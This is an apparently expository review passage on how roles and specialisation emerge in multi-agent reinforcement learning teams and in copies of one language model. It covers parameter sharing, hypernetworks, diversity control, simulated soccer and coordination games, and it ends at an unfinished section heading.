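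Agents that take turns do badly in this game because they lose their accumulated bonus each time they switch. The game is therefore better evidence for lasting roles than a game such as tag, which only requires agents to do different things at the same time. Populations of four species earned more than populations of one, both in total and per agent. Because the single species also experienced crowding, this comparison mainly shows the benefit of having more than one network. The researchers point out that one network would have to learn both diets and a rule for deciding which agent follows which.

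### Varied conditions and shared equipment

Specialists may also be useful if different methods work best under different conditions. Li argues that a population of forecasters will specialise only if it faces several conditions, the best method differs between them, and the forecasters compete for a limited reward. The winner-take-all rule created this competition.

The amount of specialisation did not reliably predict its benefit. Agents forecasting air quality had the highest specialisation index, 0.83, but the smallest advantage over a population that always used one method, 9.9%. For agents forecasting cryptocurrency prices, the index was slightly lower, at 0.79, but the advantage was 41.6%.

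Li's explanation for the low index in traffic forecasting (0.57) is also doubtful. Li argues that more conditions dilute specialisation, and traffic had six conditions while the other subjects had four. But the formula Li cites, 1 − 1/*R* for *R* conditions, gives 0.83 for six conditions and 0.75 for four, which would imply that more conditions increase specialisation.

A single forecaster could also switch methods, so varied conditions favour specialists only if learning or switching takes substantial time or resources, or if several conditions must be handled at once.

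Shared equipment can create a similar advantage. In the simulated kitchens of *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, two agents that each make a whole soup have to wait for each other if there is only one pot or a narrow passage. Agents specialised more in such kitchens than in kitchens with two pots. But they also specialised more as the number of possible situations grew, even where two generalists would have been faster. The researchers suggest that a narrow job is easier to learn, so training can produce specialists that slow the team down.

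## Can agents that share one network learn different roles?

The training method can stop roles from forming even where specialists would help a team. Many engineers use parameter sharing, in which every agent runs on the same weights. Giving the network a label that identifies each agent lets it respond differently to each one, but it does not always learn separate roles. Engineers can instead give agents some private weights, or change the training so that agents have to differ.

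### Why teams share weights

Suppose seven agents act for 1,000 steps. Together they produce 7,000 examples of an observation, an action and its result. A shared network learns from all 7,000, whereas separate networks would each learn from only 1,000. When one agent finds a way round a wall, its teammates can therefore use it too. Sharing also leaves only one network to store and update. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to work by Tan in 1993. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reports that sharing sped up training in simulated StarCraft battles.

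The savings are larger for language models, which can have billions of weights. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a system for training groups of these models, lets a designer share one model across all roles, give each role its own model, or share one among several related roles. Separate models encourage specialisation but take more memory and computation. Private adapters are a compromise that needs less of both, because the agents still share the large frozen model.

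Sharing a network is a problem when agents need to respond differently to the same observation. If two Cleanup players stand side by side and the team does well when one cleans and the other eats, their experiences push the shared weights in opposite directions. The changes cancel out, as in the XOR game, so the network learns nothing from the success.

### What a label makes possible

Terry and colleagues prove that one network with agent labels can, in principle, do anything that separate networks can. Labelled agents never receive exactly the same input. If π₁ to πₙ are the best separate policies for *n* agents, a single policy can therefore copy them all by following the rule

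π(*o*, *i*) = π*ᵢ*(*o*)

where *o* is the observation and *i* is the agent's number. The policy checks the number and then does what that agent's own policy would do.

Terry and colleagues describe this as a proof that labels allow training to converge on optimal policies, but the argument shows only that a suitable policy exists. It does not show that an algorithm will find that policy when it starts from random weights and learns from all the agents' experience at once.

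### Why training can still fail

Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HyperMARL* with a larger game similar to the XOR game. Each of *n* agents chooses one of *n* actions. If *k* agents choose the same action, each earns 1/*k* points, so an agent that is alone in its choice earns 1. The agents play ten rounds and can see what everyone chose in the previous round. The table shows the average reward over ten seeds. Its last column, calculated from the rules, shows the average reward for agents that choose at random.

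| Agents | Separate networks | Shared network with labels | Shared network without labels | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

Agents that choose the same action split one point, so the average reward is the number of different actions chosen divided by the number of agents. Agents that shared a network without labels all made the same choice. With labels, sixteen agents used only about two different actions. Agents with separate networks did much better, but with sixteen agents they only matched random choice, so they had hardly learned to divide the actions either. The networks were small and training lasted only 10,000 steps.

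In a second game, agents earned the most by all choosing the same action. The shared network without labels got the full reward at every team size. Separate networks averaged 0.83 with two agents but 0.07 with sixteen, and the shared network with labels fell from 0.91 to 0.55. Labels therefore made agreement harder in this game, even though they were too weak to produce a good division of labour in the first.

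To find out why, Tessera and colleagues compared the agents' gradients using cosine similarity. An agent's gradient is the list of changes to the weights computed from its experience. The similarity can be negative here because each change can be an increase or a decrease. In the labelled network it was negative, so the agents' experiences pushed the weights in opposing directions. When the researchers removed the observations and left only the labels, the similarity rose to about zero and the team earned more reward at every size. The labelled network also stayed close to the best possible reward in a one-round version of the game, where there was nothing to observe.

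The researchers conclude that the trouble comes from processing labels and observations with the same weights. A weight change that helps agent 3 also alters what agent 5 does when it sees something similar. This interference does not always prevent agents from learning different roles. Fu and colleagues found that two agents sharing a labelled network did as well in the Bridge game as two with separate networks. Tessera and colleagues found the same for teams of two and four in a navigation task, perhaps because those agents received a reward at every step.

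### A network that writes other networks

Discarding the observations is not a practical solution, because a cleaner has to see the dirt. Tessera and colleagues instead use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork receives only the agent's label and produces a policy for that agent, and the policy receives only the observation. In the simplest version, agent *i*'s weights are

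θ*ᵢ* = *b* + *wᵢ*

where *b* is a list of weights common to all agents and *wᵢ* is a list that belongs to agent *i*. If the cleaner's experience calls for a change of +0.3 and the eater's for −0.3, the changes cancel in *b* but survive in the two private lists. Without *b*, this would amount to training separate networks. A more elaborate version passes the label through several layers, so that agents can share more of what they learn.

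In a task called Dispersion, four agents did best by each collecting a different piece of food. Agents with the hypernetwork earned as much as agents with separate networks and had a similar System Neural Diversity. An ordinary shared network did worse, even with as many trainable weights as the hypernetwork. Performance also fell when the researchers made the hypernetwork process labels and observations together, which is the most direct evidence for their explanation.

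In a harder task, 17 agents each controlled part of a simulated human body. The hypernetwork scored 6,544, separate networks scored 6,188, and a shared network with labels scored 566. The hypernetwork's results varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval from 3,868 to 6,665. This shows that a shared system can hold many different policies, but it does not show that identical agents will specialise, because body parts are not interchangeable.

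For small teams, hypernetworks need more weights than separate networks, although the total hardly grows as agents join. In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) try to save weights differently, by breaking the shared network's weights into patterns, each with a strength. All agents use the same patterns, but each learns its own adjustments to the strengths.

### Rewarding agents for being different

These designs allow agents to differ but give them no extra incentive to do so. Some earlier methods, such as ROMA, added one. In ROMA, each agent's role is a set of three numbers that depends on its current observation and is drawn partly at random. A hypernetwork then turns the role into a policy. Two extra terms in the training objective shape the roles. One makes an agent's role predictable from its past behaviour, so that it does not change too quickly. The other pushes any two agents either to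 have similar roles or to behave differently.

In a battle between 10 identical marines and 11 enemies, the marines' roles first depended on their positions. By the eighth step the roles depended on health, with the healthiest marines moving forward to draw fire while the injured retreated. Wang and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength, but it means ROMA roles can be temporary, since a marine at the front would lose that role if its health fell.

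Jiang and Lu (2021), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, point out that agents which start with the same observation will also start with similar ROMA roles. Their own method trains a classifier, a network that guesses which agent made a given observation. Agent *i* then receives

*r* + α*p*(*i* | *oᵢ*)

where *r* is the team's reward, *p*(*i* | *oᵢ*) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct agent, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose four agents start in the middle of a maze with four rooms. At first, the classifier gives each agent a probability of about 0.25 everywhere. If the first agent happens to visit the north room more often, the probability there might rise to 0.7 for that agent and fall to 0.1 for the others. The first agent then earns a larger bonus by returning, which makes its visits still easier to recognise.

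Jiang and Lu ran this experiment with food in the rooms. Under an ordinary method, three of the four agents went to the same room, while agents with the bonus spread out over all four rooms. When the researchers gave all the agents the same starting weights, the bonus alone became much less effective, because the classifier had little to tell the agents apart. Two additions to the classifier's training restored the result. One encourages similar guesses for observations that an agent makes close together in time, and the other encourages confident guesses.

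In another task, four firefighters shared a tank with four units of water. Ordinary agents put out four fires and ran out of water. With the bonus, two agents pumped water from the river while the other two fought fires in different areas. The agents in these small tasks had separate networks. Agents shared a network with labels only in a 20-agent battle and a 10-a-side football game, where the method also beat the alternatives.

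The bonus can conflict with the task, since an agent can earn it just by standing somewhere unusual. A large α reduced the team's reward in the maze, and in the two larger games Jiang and Lu lowered α to zero during training. The method also fails if every agent sees the whole environment, because the classifier can't tell agents apart when their observations are identical.

### Setting the amount of difference

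Diversity Control leaves the reward alone and builds the difference into the policies. In this method, which Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) introduced in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a shared network proposes an action and a private network for each agent proposes a deviation from it. The method then stretches or shrinks the deviations until the team has the System Neural Diversity (SND) that the designer chose:

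π*ᵢ*(*o*) = *s*(*o*) + (target SND / current SND) × *dᵢ*(*o*)

where *s*(*o*) is the shared proposal, *dᵢ*(*o*) is agent *i*'s deviation, and the current SND is that of the deviations before rescaling.

Suppose two robots each choose a force between −1 and 1, and there is only one observation. The shared proposal is 0.2 and the deviations are 0.1 and −0.1, so the current SND is 0.2. If the target is 0.5, the method multiplies both deviations by 2.5. The robots then choose forces of 0.45 and −0.05, which are 0.5 apart. The shared proposal doesn't affect this gap because it shifts both forces equally. If the target is 0, both robots choose 0.2, as they would with ordinary parameter sharing.

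Adding a second observation, for which both deviations are zero, halves the average gap between the deviations to 0.1, so the multiplier rises to 5. The robots' forces are now 1 apart for the first observation and equal for the second, so the average difference is still 0.5. Training cannot change this average, but it can shift the difference to the situations where it earns the most reward. When two robots had to reach different goals, they differed most in the area between the goals and acted alike where both goals lay in the same direction.

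Holding agents at a higher SND than they reached on their own sometimes led to better strategies. When two agents chased a third without any constraint, they reached an SND of 0.3 and both ran straight at it. Held at 0.6, they earned almost twice as much reward, with tactics such as closing in from both sides. The third agent had stopped learning early in training, so these tactics may partly have exploited a fixed opponent. In Dispersion, unconstrained agents still sometimes chased the same food at the end of training, while teams held at an SND of 6 learned to split up perfectly. In a task that rewarded similar behaviour, agents did better when held at a lower SND than they reached on their own.

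The designer has to know roughly how different the agents should be for a given task. Tessera and colleagues had trouble finding good values for teams of more than two. Bettini and colleagues suggest setting a range instead of an exact value, or training repeatedly at different levels. Diversity Control also leaves the choice of roles to training, because a target SND does not specify which agent should differ or how.

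### Private and shared adapters

Mao and Perrault (August 2026) compared private and shared weights in teams of small language models. The models could not play at all when they had to choose single moves. In Cleanup, an untrained model fired its cleaning beam in 96% of its choices, often at dry land, and never turned to face the dirt. They therefore gave each agent a menu of longer actions, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple" at a particular place. The model picks an action, and an ordinary program plans the moves.

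In the main version, each agent has its own adapter, and all the agents learn from one team reward. Each training round in Cleanup has four episodes. If the team collects 40, 50, 60 and 70 apples, the algorithm makes every choice in the last two episodes more likely and every choice in the first two less likely. A cleaner can therefore learn to clean without ever picking an apple. But the algorithm also makes idling more likely if an agent happens to stand still in a good episode.

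The table compares the teams' average scores over 20 test episodes. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from six patches, and a patch dies if they pick it bare. In the kitchen, each of the two cooks can reach everything needed to make soup.

| Training | Cleanup (apples) | Commons Harvest (apples) | Kitchen (soups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private adapters | 93.25 | 95.68 | 6.80 |
| One shared adapter | 0.10 | 90.44 | 2.25 |
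| No training | 0.00 | 76.63 | 0.20 |
| Private adapters, no menu | 59.70 | 91.74 | 0.00 |

The shared adapter did almost as well as the private ones in Commons Harvest, which requires restraint but no separate roles, but it failed in Cleanup. During training, the Cleanup team with the shared adapter occasionally collected about 55 apples before its harvest dropped again. Mao and Perrault explain that a single adapter could briefly express one role but could not maintain both cleaning and eating at once. The sample prompts in their paper include each agent's number. If the shared adapter also received these numbers, they were not enough for the agents to learn different roles, much as in Tessera and colleagues' experiments.

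The Cleanup team with private adapters split into three eaters, three cleaners and a near-idle helper. The cleaners ate nothing, and each eater collected about 57 to 60 apples. That makes at least 171 apples in total, far more than the team's average of 93, so these counts presumably come from a different test or cover more than one episode.

Private weights did not guarantee roles. In the last row of the table, agents wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from the menu. All seven ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode. Mao and Perrault infer that the menu helps each adapter settle into a role. This team's results varied widely, but it still averaged 60 apples, so agents could earn a substantial reward without lasting roles.

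### When one cook does most of the work

The cooks' reward rose in the kitchen even though they cooperated little. One cook chose to load onions 69% of the time and also handled the later stages of the work, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. They never passed anything across the counter. Mao and Perrault call this a team of one worker and one idler, and argue that a rising reward does not show that agents are cooperating.

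Their own test suggests that the second cook helped. Working alone, one cook delivered four soups and the other two, but together they averaged 6.8. But each cook may have done worse alone only because it had always trained with a partner.

In a second kitchen, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window, so neither cook could make a soup alone. Trained pairs delivered 7.57 soups on average by passing onions across the counter. Because the layout determined each cook's job, this result shows little about how identical agents come to differ.

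### How firm is the comparison?

Mao and Perrault repeated the main version with five training seeds on each of four small models, and every model learned to play all three games. The average in Cleanup ranged from 60 to 106 apples, with large differences between seeds for three of the models. They compared private and shared adapters using only one model and one training seed. The 20 test episodes show how consistently those teams played, but not how often a shared adapter would fail if retrained. They also checked the split into eaters and cleaners on only one seed.

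*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared separate adapters with a shared adapter in teams whose designers had assigned the roles. In one team, three models solved a problem and a fourth combined their answers. With a mid-sized model, this team scored 50.9% on mathematics problems using a separate adapter for each of the two roles, and 46.5% using a shared adapter. The shared adapter might have done better with different training settings.

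Zeng and colleagues traced much of the gap to the algorithm averaging over the words in each output, which gave a word in a short verdict far more weight than a word in a long solution. The roles with short outputs dominated the updates, and the models that solved the problems learned slowly. After they corrected the weighting, the shared adapter learned as fast as the separate ones and reached the same peak. They too trained each combination only once. They also assigned the roles, which makes them easier to learn than roles that agents must work out for themselves.

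Agents with shared weights can also divide work by storing their differences in memory. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for language-model agents with no labels or assigned roles. Each agent sees only its own information and messages from its neighbours, and can record a commitment and revise it later. On a task that required 64 agents to combine private information, the system succeeded 58% of the time, compared with about 15% for simpler methods. Once chance or circumstances have made the agents differ, a recorded commitment can keep an agent on its job. Because the agents share weights, two that swapped memories and places would also swap jobs.

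## What roles have formed in trained teams, and did they help?

Soccer suits the study of roles because a pass or a save is easy to recognise. In *Learning Roles* (1997), Balch gave simulated soccer robots the same set of skills and let each robot learn for itself when to use them, then measured how well the teams played and how much their members differed. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok studied the same question with neural networks in experiments first posted in December 2024. A goalkeeper appeared in their teams.

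### Soccer players that learned to spread out

The players had identical bodies and shared one reward. The team earned 100 points for scoring a goal and lost 100 for conceding one. It also earned 10 points for every unit of distance the ball moved towards the opponents' goal and lost 10 for every unit the ball moved away. Each match ended at the first goal or after 500 steps (50 seconds of play). The opponents followed a hand-written program, which the researchers made stronger as training went on.

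To compare teams, the researchers used Diversity Control to hold them at different levels of System Neural Diversity (SND), with uniform teams at 0.

Uniform players learned to crowd around the ball. Moving the ball was the main source of reward, and a group pushing together could sometimes force it to the goal. But the players were too close together to pass, and an opponent who got the ball past the group met no further defenders. Bettini and colleagues compare this to how people play before they have been coached. In principle a uniform team could do better. Every player could observe where its teammates were, so a shared policy could have included the rule "stay back if you are nearest your own goal", but training did not produce such a rule.

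In two-a-side matches, teams held at a moderate SND learned to pass. In one match, a player ignored the ball and ran straight towards the opponents' goal, while its partner dribbled past an opponent in the corner and passed the ball across for the first player to score. In another, one player blocked an opponent so that its partner could reach the ball undisturbed. When players could move the ball only by running into it, an SND of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5, so more diversity was not always better. When they could also kick, which gave them more ways to differ, teams held at 0.75 recovered fastest after the researchers added strong opponents.

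The same pattern appeared in five-a-side matches. Without kicking, teams with controlled diversity averaged a score of about 1, meaning they scored in almost every match, while uniform teams averaged 0.75. With kicking, teams with controlled diversity again did best, and teams with no limit on diversity failed. The researchers attribute this failure to slow learning, because the players did not share skills they all needed. These results come from 480 matches for each of three training seeds.

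The researchers show a goalkeeper in two of the diverse teams, one that could kick the ball and one that could not. It waited in its own goal and intercepted opponents who broke through. In another match, one player led the attack while the other four formed two lines of defence. The diverse teams' higher scores could therefore be due to either the goalkeeper or wider coverage of the pitch, and comparing whole teams' scores can't show which. A clone test, which replaces the goalkeeper with a copy of a teammate, would help separate the two explanations.

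Finally, Bettini and colleagues had their best diverse team play their best uniform team 10,000 times. The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches. The rest were losses or draws, in which neither team scored within 500 steps. The diverse team also had more possession and spent more time in its opponents' half. Over that many matches, luck could shift the winning percentage by only about one point, but the experiment compared only one trained team of each kind.

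Both of these teams scored in almost every match against the hand-written opponents. Since uniform teams averaged only 0.75, other uniform training runs must have gone much worse. Controlled diversity may therefore have made training more reliable as well as producing a stronger best team.

### Did the goalkeeper emerge?

It is debatable whether roles are emergent when the designer sets a target for how different the players must be. Bettini and colleagues argue that they are, because their method prescribes no particular behaviour. They compare the target to a coach who encourages players to do different things.

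The target doesn't set how the differences are spread across the team or what role each player takes. An SND of 0.2 could mean that every pair of players is 0.2 apart, or that one player is 0.5 apart from four identical teammates. Measurements of each pair showed that the goalkeeper was far from everyone else, so training produced something closer to the second arrangement. Training also led the odd player to guard the goal, although the reward only penalised conceding goals and didn't refer to a player guarding one.

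However, the players had to differ somehow, and the researchers tried several targets to find the best. The goalkeeper is good evidence that training can discover a useful role once agents have to differ, but weaker evidence that identical soccer players will specialise if left alone. Other teams have specialised without a target, such as the predators that Fernandez and colleagues trained and the Cleanup players with private adapters.

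The starting formation may have influenced who became the goalkeeper, because the five players began each match in a 1-2-2 formation, with some random variation. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave some teams players with different bodies: a large, slow goalkeeper, defenders of average size and speed, and small, fast attackers. They trained these diverse teams and uniform teams in the 1-2-2 formation, then lined the players up in random order. Diverse players kept their roles wherever they started. Uniform players had been inferring their roles from their starting positions, and now all followed the same strategy. Uniform teams can have roles too, but the roles may disappear when the circumstances that produced them change.

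### Finding food and recovering from disruption

Differences between agents can also help a team discover a reward. Bettini and colleagues put four agents at a crossroads with food at the end of each corridor. The longest corridor was three times as long as the shortest. The team earned a point for each piece of food and nothing for getting closer to it. Agents could see only the squares immediately around them and did not know where they were, so they all saw the same thing until one reached food.

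Uniform agents all went to the same piece of food. With agent labels, a shared network could send them in different directions, but these teams got less reward and learned more slowly than the most diverse teams. The researchers set only a minimum System Neural Diversity (SND) in this experiment. Only teams with a high minimum found the food at the end of the longest corridor, and this held across six training seeds. Bettini and colleagues had already found in their work on SND that controlling diversity during exploration can lead agents to the best policy sooner.

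The crossroads is a version of the XOR game with four agents and four corridors. It favours diverse teams because the agents' observations give them no basis for choosing different corridors. If the agents could see one another, they might spread out without separate policies, as agents did in the goal-capture experiments of Amir and colleagues.

Another experiment tested whether agents keep a role after they stop needing it. Two agents of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, had to pass through two gaps in a wall. At first both gaps were wide enough for either agent. Teams with separate networks and teams with a shared network both learned to do this, and the separate networks computed similar policies. After 100 rounds of training, the researchers made one gap too narrow for the larger agent, and both kinds of team began to fail about half the time.

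Over the next 600 rounds, teams with separate networks learned to send the larger agent through the larger gap, but teams with a shared network did not. When the researchers widened the gap again, both kinds of team returned to full reward. SND stayed high in the teams with separate networks, which had kept the skill. When the gap narrowed once more 200 rounds later, their performance did not change, while the teams with a shared network failed as before.

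The agents differed physically, so this experiment provides little evidence about how identical agents come to specialise. The comparison was also harder for the shared network than necessary, because no agent observed its own size and the network therefore had no direct information about which agent it was controlling. Adding a label or a size reading might have solved this problem. The experiment does show that a learned difference can outlast the conditions that made it useful, and that two teams with the same reward can differ in how well they will cope with a change.

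### Roles that any agent can take

Agents that share a policy can also play different parts in a plan. Deka and Sycara (2020), in *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, trained five guards and five attackers in a game called FortAttack. Every agent can fire a laser that kills opponents. The attackers win if any of them reaches the guards' fort, and the guards win if they kill all the attackers or hold them off until time runs out.

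The members of each team shared a single network, without labels. Each agent observed the position, direction and velocity of every other agent, and its reward combined its own performance with the team's. Both teams learned at the same time, so each had to adapt as the other improved. The guards first learned to fire continuously in front of the fort. The attackers responded by approaching from all sides, and the guards then learned to spread out.

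The attackers' next tactic required them to behave differently from one another. Most advanced on the right while one held back on the left. While the guards fired at the larger group, the lone attacker slipped past to the fort. Deka and Sycara also recorded how much weight one guard's network gave to each attacker. The weight on an attacker advancing from the right grew first, and the weight on the lone attacker rose only once that attacker was near the fort.

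The agents started in random positions, so they had different observations and one policy could produce both parts of the plan, much as it did for the corridor robots. Deka and Sycara see sharing a policy as an advantage because any agent can replace one that dies during a game or breaks down on a mission. A soccer team that lost its specialist goalkeeper might have no other player whose policy would guard the goal.

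Different opponents may partly explain why the FortAttack agents split up while the uniform soccer players bunched together. Bunching was good enough to beat the hand-written soccer program most of the time, whereas the guards in FortAttack kept learning until simple attacks stopped working. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) fits this explanation. Its attacker trained against a collection of earlier defenders, and with a teammate beside it, the attacker learned to pass or run alone depending on how the defender reacted and where the ball was.

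Learning opponents also make it harder to say whether a role helped. The lone attacker helped its team win until the guards learned to cover a wider area, and then the attackers' reward fell again. Deka and Sycara later trained guards against all the attacking strategies, choosing one at random for each game. The guards' reward then rose steadily instead of going up and down.

### When fixed roles get in the way

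An agent that always does one job may never discover why it should help with another. In the supply chain of *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, only agents that changed places learned to help one another over eight training runs. Each agent earned a point for every item it processed at its own centre. The centre had a 25% chance of breaking down after each item, so without repairs it would process four items on average. A repair took two agents, so one had to leave its own centre and risk missing items there. An agent with a fixed place had little reason to start helping, since this was worthwhile only if others were likely to help in return.

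Among the agents that changed places, those that benefited most directly from helping were the first to help. In one typical run, whichever agent was at the second centre learned to repair the first, because its own items came from there. The agent at the first centre later learned to repair the second, because its neighbour would repair the first only while the second was working. When the researchers then gave the third centre to an agent that had never learned to help, the agent at the fourth centre, which had been trained to cooperate, stopped helping it.

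This result concerns positions that the designer fixed, and each agent received only its own points. Under a shared reward, a helper would have benefited from a repair even if no other agent helped it in return. The researchers do not expect their conclusions to apply generally.

Fixed roles can also fail because the right role can change partway through a task. Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a task in which one agent has to stand on a pressure plate to hold a door open for its teammates. Once they are through, one of them can stand on a second plate on the far side. The first agent then has to leave its plate and follow, so an agent that only ever holds the plate gets left behind.

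Their method assigns behaviours when something important happens, such as a door opening or a teammate dropping out. A hypernetwork receives all the agents' observations and produces a small set of extra weights for each agent, which stays in place until the next event. Because behaviours can pass from one agent to another, they also replaced SND with a measure of the distance between behaviours, regardless of which agent is using them.

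Only this method solved the pressure-plate task. When the hypernetwork assigned behaviour just once, at the start, the last agent remained stuck behind the door. The rest of the system was the same, so this is good evidence that changing roles during the task mattered. The system also coped when the researchers removed the agent that first reached the second plate, although its training had not included this disruption.

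Büchi and colleagues also tested their method on a football game, where it completed nearly every episode, while four other methods, including Diversity Control, completed almost none. They attribute the gap to moments such as a change of possession, when players need new roles. This result is harder to interpret than the pressure-plate result because the methods differ in several ways. One of the failing methods could change each agent's behaviour at every step, so the freedom to change roles was not enough to succeed. The successful method also relied on a central network with access to every agent's observations, and on a list of important events the researchers had written in advance.

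Diversity Control succeeded at soccer but failed in the later study. The two studies used different games and training set-ups, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that the benefit of a lasting role depends heavily on the task. A goalkeeper can stay in goal for a whole match, while the agent on the pressure plate has to detect when its job is over.

### Agents that learn to do nothing

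When agents share a reward, one may also end up with no useful role. Sunehag and colleagues described this in 2017 as the "lazy agent" problem. It results from poor credit assignment, which means that training doesn't correctly identify which agent's actions produced the reward.

Suppose two robots share a reward for carrying boxes, and one becomes good at it before the other. The one still learning moves more or less at random and sometimes blocks its partner's path. The team earns more when that robot stands still, so training teaches it to stand still. It then gets no practice at carrying boxes, even though two skilled robots would earn more than one.

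This resembles the feedback that creates useful roles, except that the slower agent finds no second job. Sunehag and colleagues proposed value-decomposition networks, which split the team's expected reward into a contribution from each agent, so that each gets fairer credit during training. The problem has persisted in newer systems, as the near-idle Cleanup player and the waiting cook in Mao and Perrault's experiments show.

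Idle agents are easy to mistake for specialists, because a team with one worker and one idler can have a high SND, and a good goalkeeper also spends much of a match standing still. A more direct test is to remove the agent and let the others continue. A team should concede more goals without a useful goalkeeper, but if it does just as well with one robot fewer, the missing robot was probably idle. A drop in reward is less conclusive, since the others may only have adapted to having a teammate. Standing still can also be the most useful thing an agent can do, for example in a kitchen so narrow that a second cook would only block the first.

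## Do copies of one language model choose different actions unprompted?

Copies of one language model usually do not choose different actions unprompted. Many of the trained teams in the previous section had members with different weights, whereas copies of a language model always have the same weights. A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities that depend on its weights and the text so far. Copies that read the same text can therefore differ only through these random draws.

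Random sampling often does little to make copies of one model choose different actions, because the model puts most of the probability on one answer. In the XOR game, where two agents must choose different jobs, such copies succeed less than 50% of the time, the rate they would achieve if each tossed a fair coin.

### Matching and differing

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared 16 language models with 301 people. They asked 12 open-ended questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour", under three kinds of instruction. The first required only a valid answer, the second rewarded matching an unseen partner's answer, and the third rewarded giving a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two answers matched.

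| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

The copies responded to the instructions, but they were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Differing is the easier task in theory, because a player that picks one of the 26 letters at random will differ from its partner 25 times in 26, whatever the partner does.

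Results varied widely between models. When copies were supposed to differ, those of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time and those of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time. The Gemma copies matched about as often when they were supposed to match. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better than the rest. One of them, o4-mini, gave about 24 different answers to each question, but two of its answers still matched 14% of the time because it gave some answers much more often than others.

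The models' written reasoning suggests that they failed because their most common strategy, when they had to differ, was to look for an obscure answer. This works if the partner has a different idea of what is obscure, but two copies can easily think of the same unusual city. Pairs of different models matched only 9% of the time. Giving each copy the age, job and other characteristics of a different person did not close the gap with humans.

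The models could produce enough valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 and then pick one at random, two copies matched 12% of the time. When one copy followed these instructions and the other followed the original ones, they matched 4% of the time, as rarely as people do. Raising the temperature also reduced matching, but not by a statistically significant amount.

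### Shared focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling called a choice that stands out to everyone a "focal point", such as the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) describe when focal points let players coordinate without communicating. If players give each equilibrium the same score for how much it stands out, and break ties in the same way, they will choose the same equilibrium, but they may not if their scores differ. Copies of one model should have similar scores, and the researchers found that models from the same family matched more often than models from different families.

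By the same argument, copies that need to choose different actions can fail because neither knows which player it is. In the XOR game, two copies might both find it natural for the first player to take job A and the second to take job B, but they can follow this plan only if each knows whether it is the first or second player.

Different positions can provide this information. Aharon and colleagues used a game in which two players have separate squares on a board and must each decide, without talking, who gets each of several discs. If they agree, the chosen player earns the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. An obvious solution is to give each disc to the nearer player. When the researchers paired the language model GPT-oss-120B with recorded human choices, the pair earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two humans. These players were not copies, but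 the game shows how players who find the same solution obvious can settle on a division once something distinguishes them.

More reasoning did not help the models match one another. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. Copies with this habit make the same choice if they see the same list.

### One-round games against a copy

Sinishaw and colleagues ran about 53,000 games in which 13 models played against copies of themselves. Each game lasted one round, so the copies could not react to earlier choices. In the two-player games, each copy saw a table of payoffs and gave a probability for each action. The researchers scored the pair's total payoff *a* as

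(*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*) otherwise,

where *O* is the best possible total, *W* is the worst, and *N* is the total at the symmetric Nash equilibrium (the lowest such total if there are several). A score of 1 is the best possible, 0 equals the Nash equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible.

In the XOR game, *N* is 1, *O* is 2 and *W* is 0. Two copies that each choose job A with probability *p* therefore score

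−(1 − 2*p*)²

which is −0.64 if *p* is 0.9 and 0 if they toss a fair coin. No value of *p* gives a positive score.

Several small models did well in games that reward matching or cooperation. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, where players do best if both take a risky action. In anti-coordination games, however, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 2 9B all scored below −0.5. In the XOR game, such a score would mean that both copies favoured the same job, each choosing it more than 85% of the time. The larger of these small models were not consistently better.

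The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination games. Copies with identical inputs could not score that high in the XOR game. If one job had a higher payoff, they could score above 0, but by calculation never above 0.5. Something in the prompts therefore almost certainly distinguished the copies.

The likeliest explanation for the high scores is that each copy knew its player number. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe the two copies as answering as "Players 1 and 2", and they do not reproduce the prompt. If each copy knew its number, the high scores would show that some models can use a label to choose different actions, but not that copies do so without one. If the small models were given the same numbers, they failed to use them.

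The researchers also tested the small models in games between teams of two or three copies. With two actions, a few models beat the Nash equilibrium in several kinds of game, but with three actions nearly all the scores were close to zero or negative. The researchers left the two commercial models out of these games because of the cost of running them, so it is unknown whether their success extends beyond pairs.

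### A label and a rule for using it

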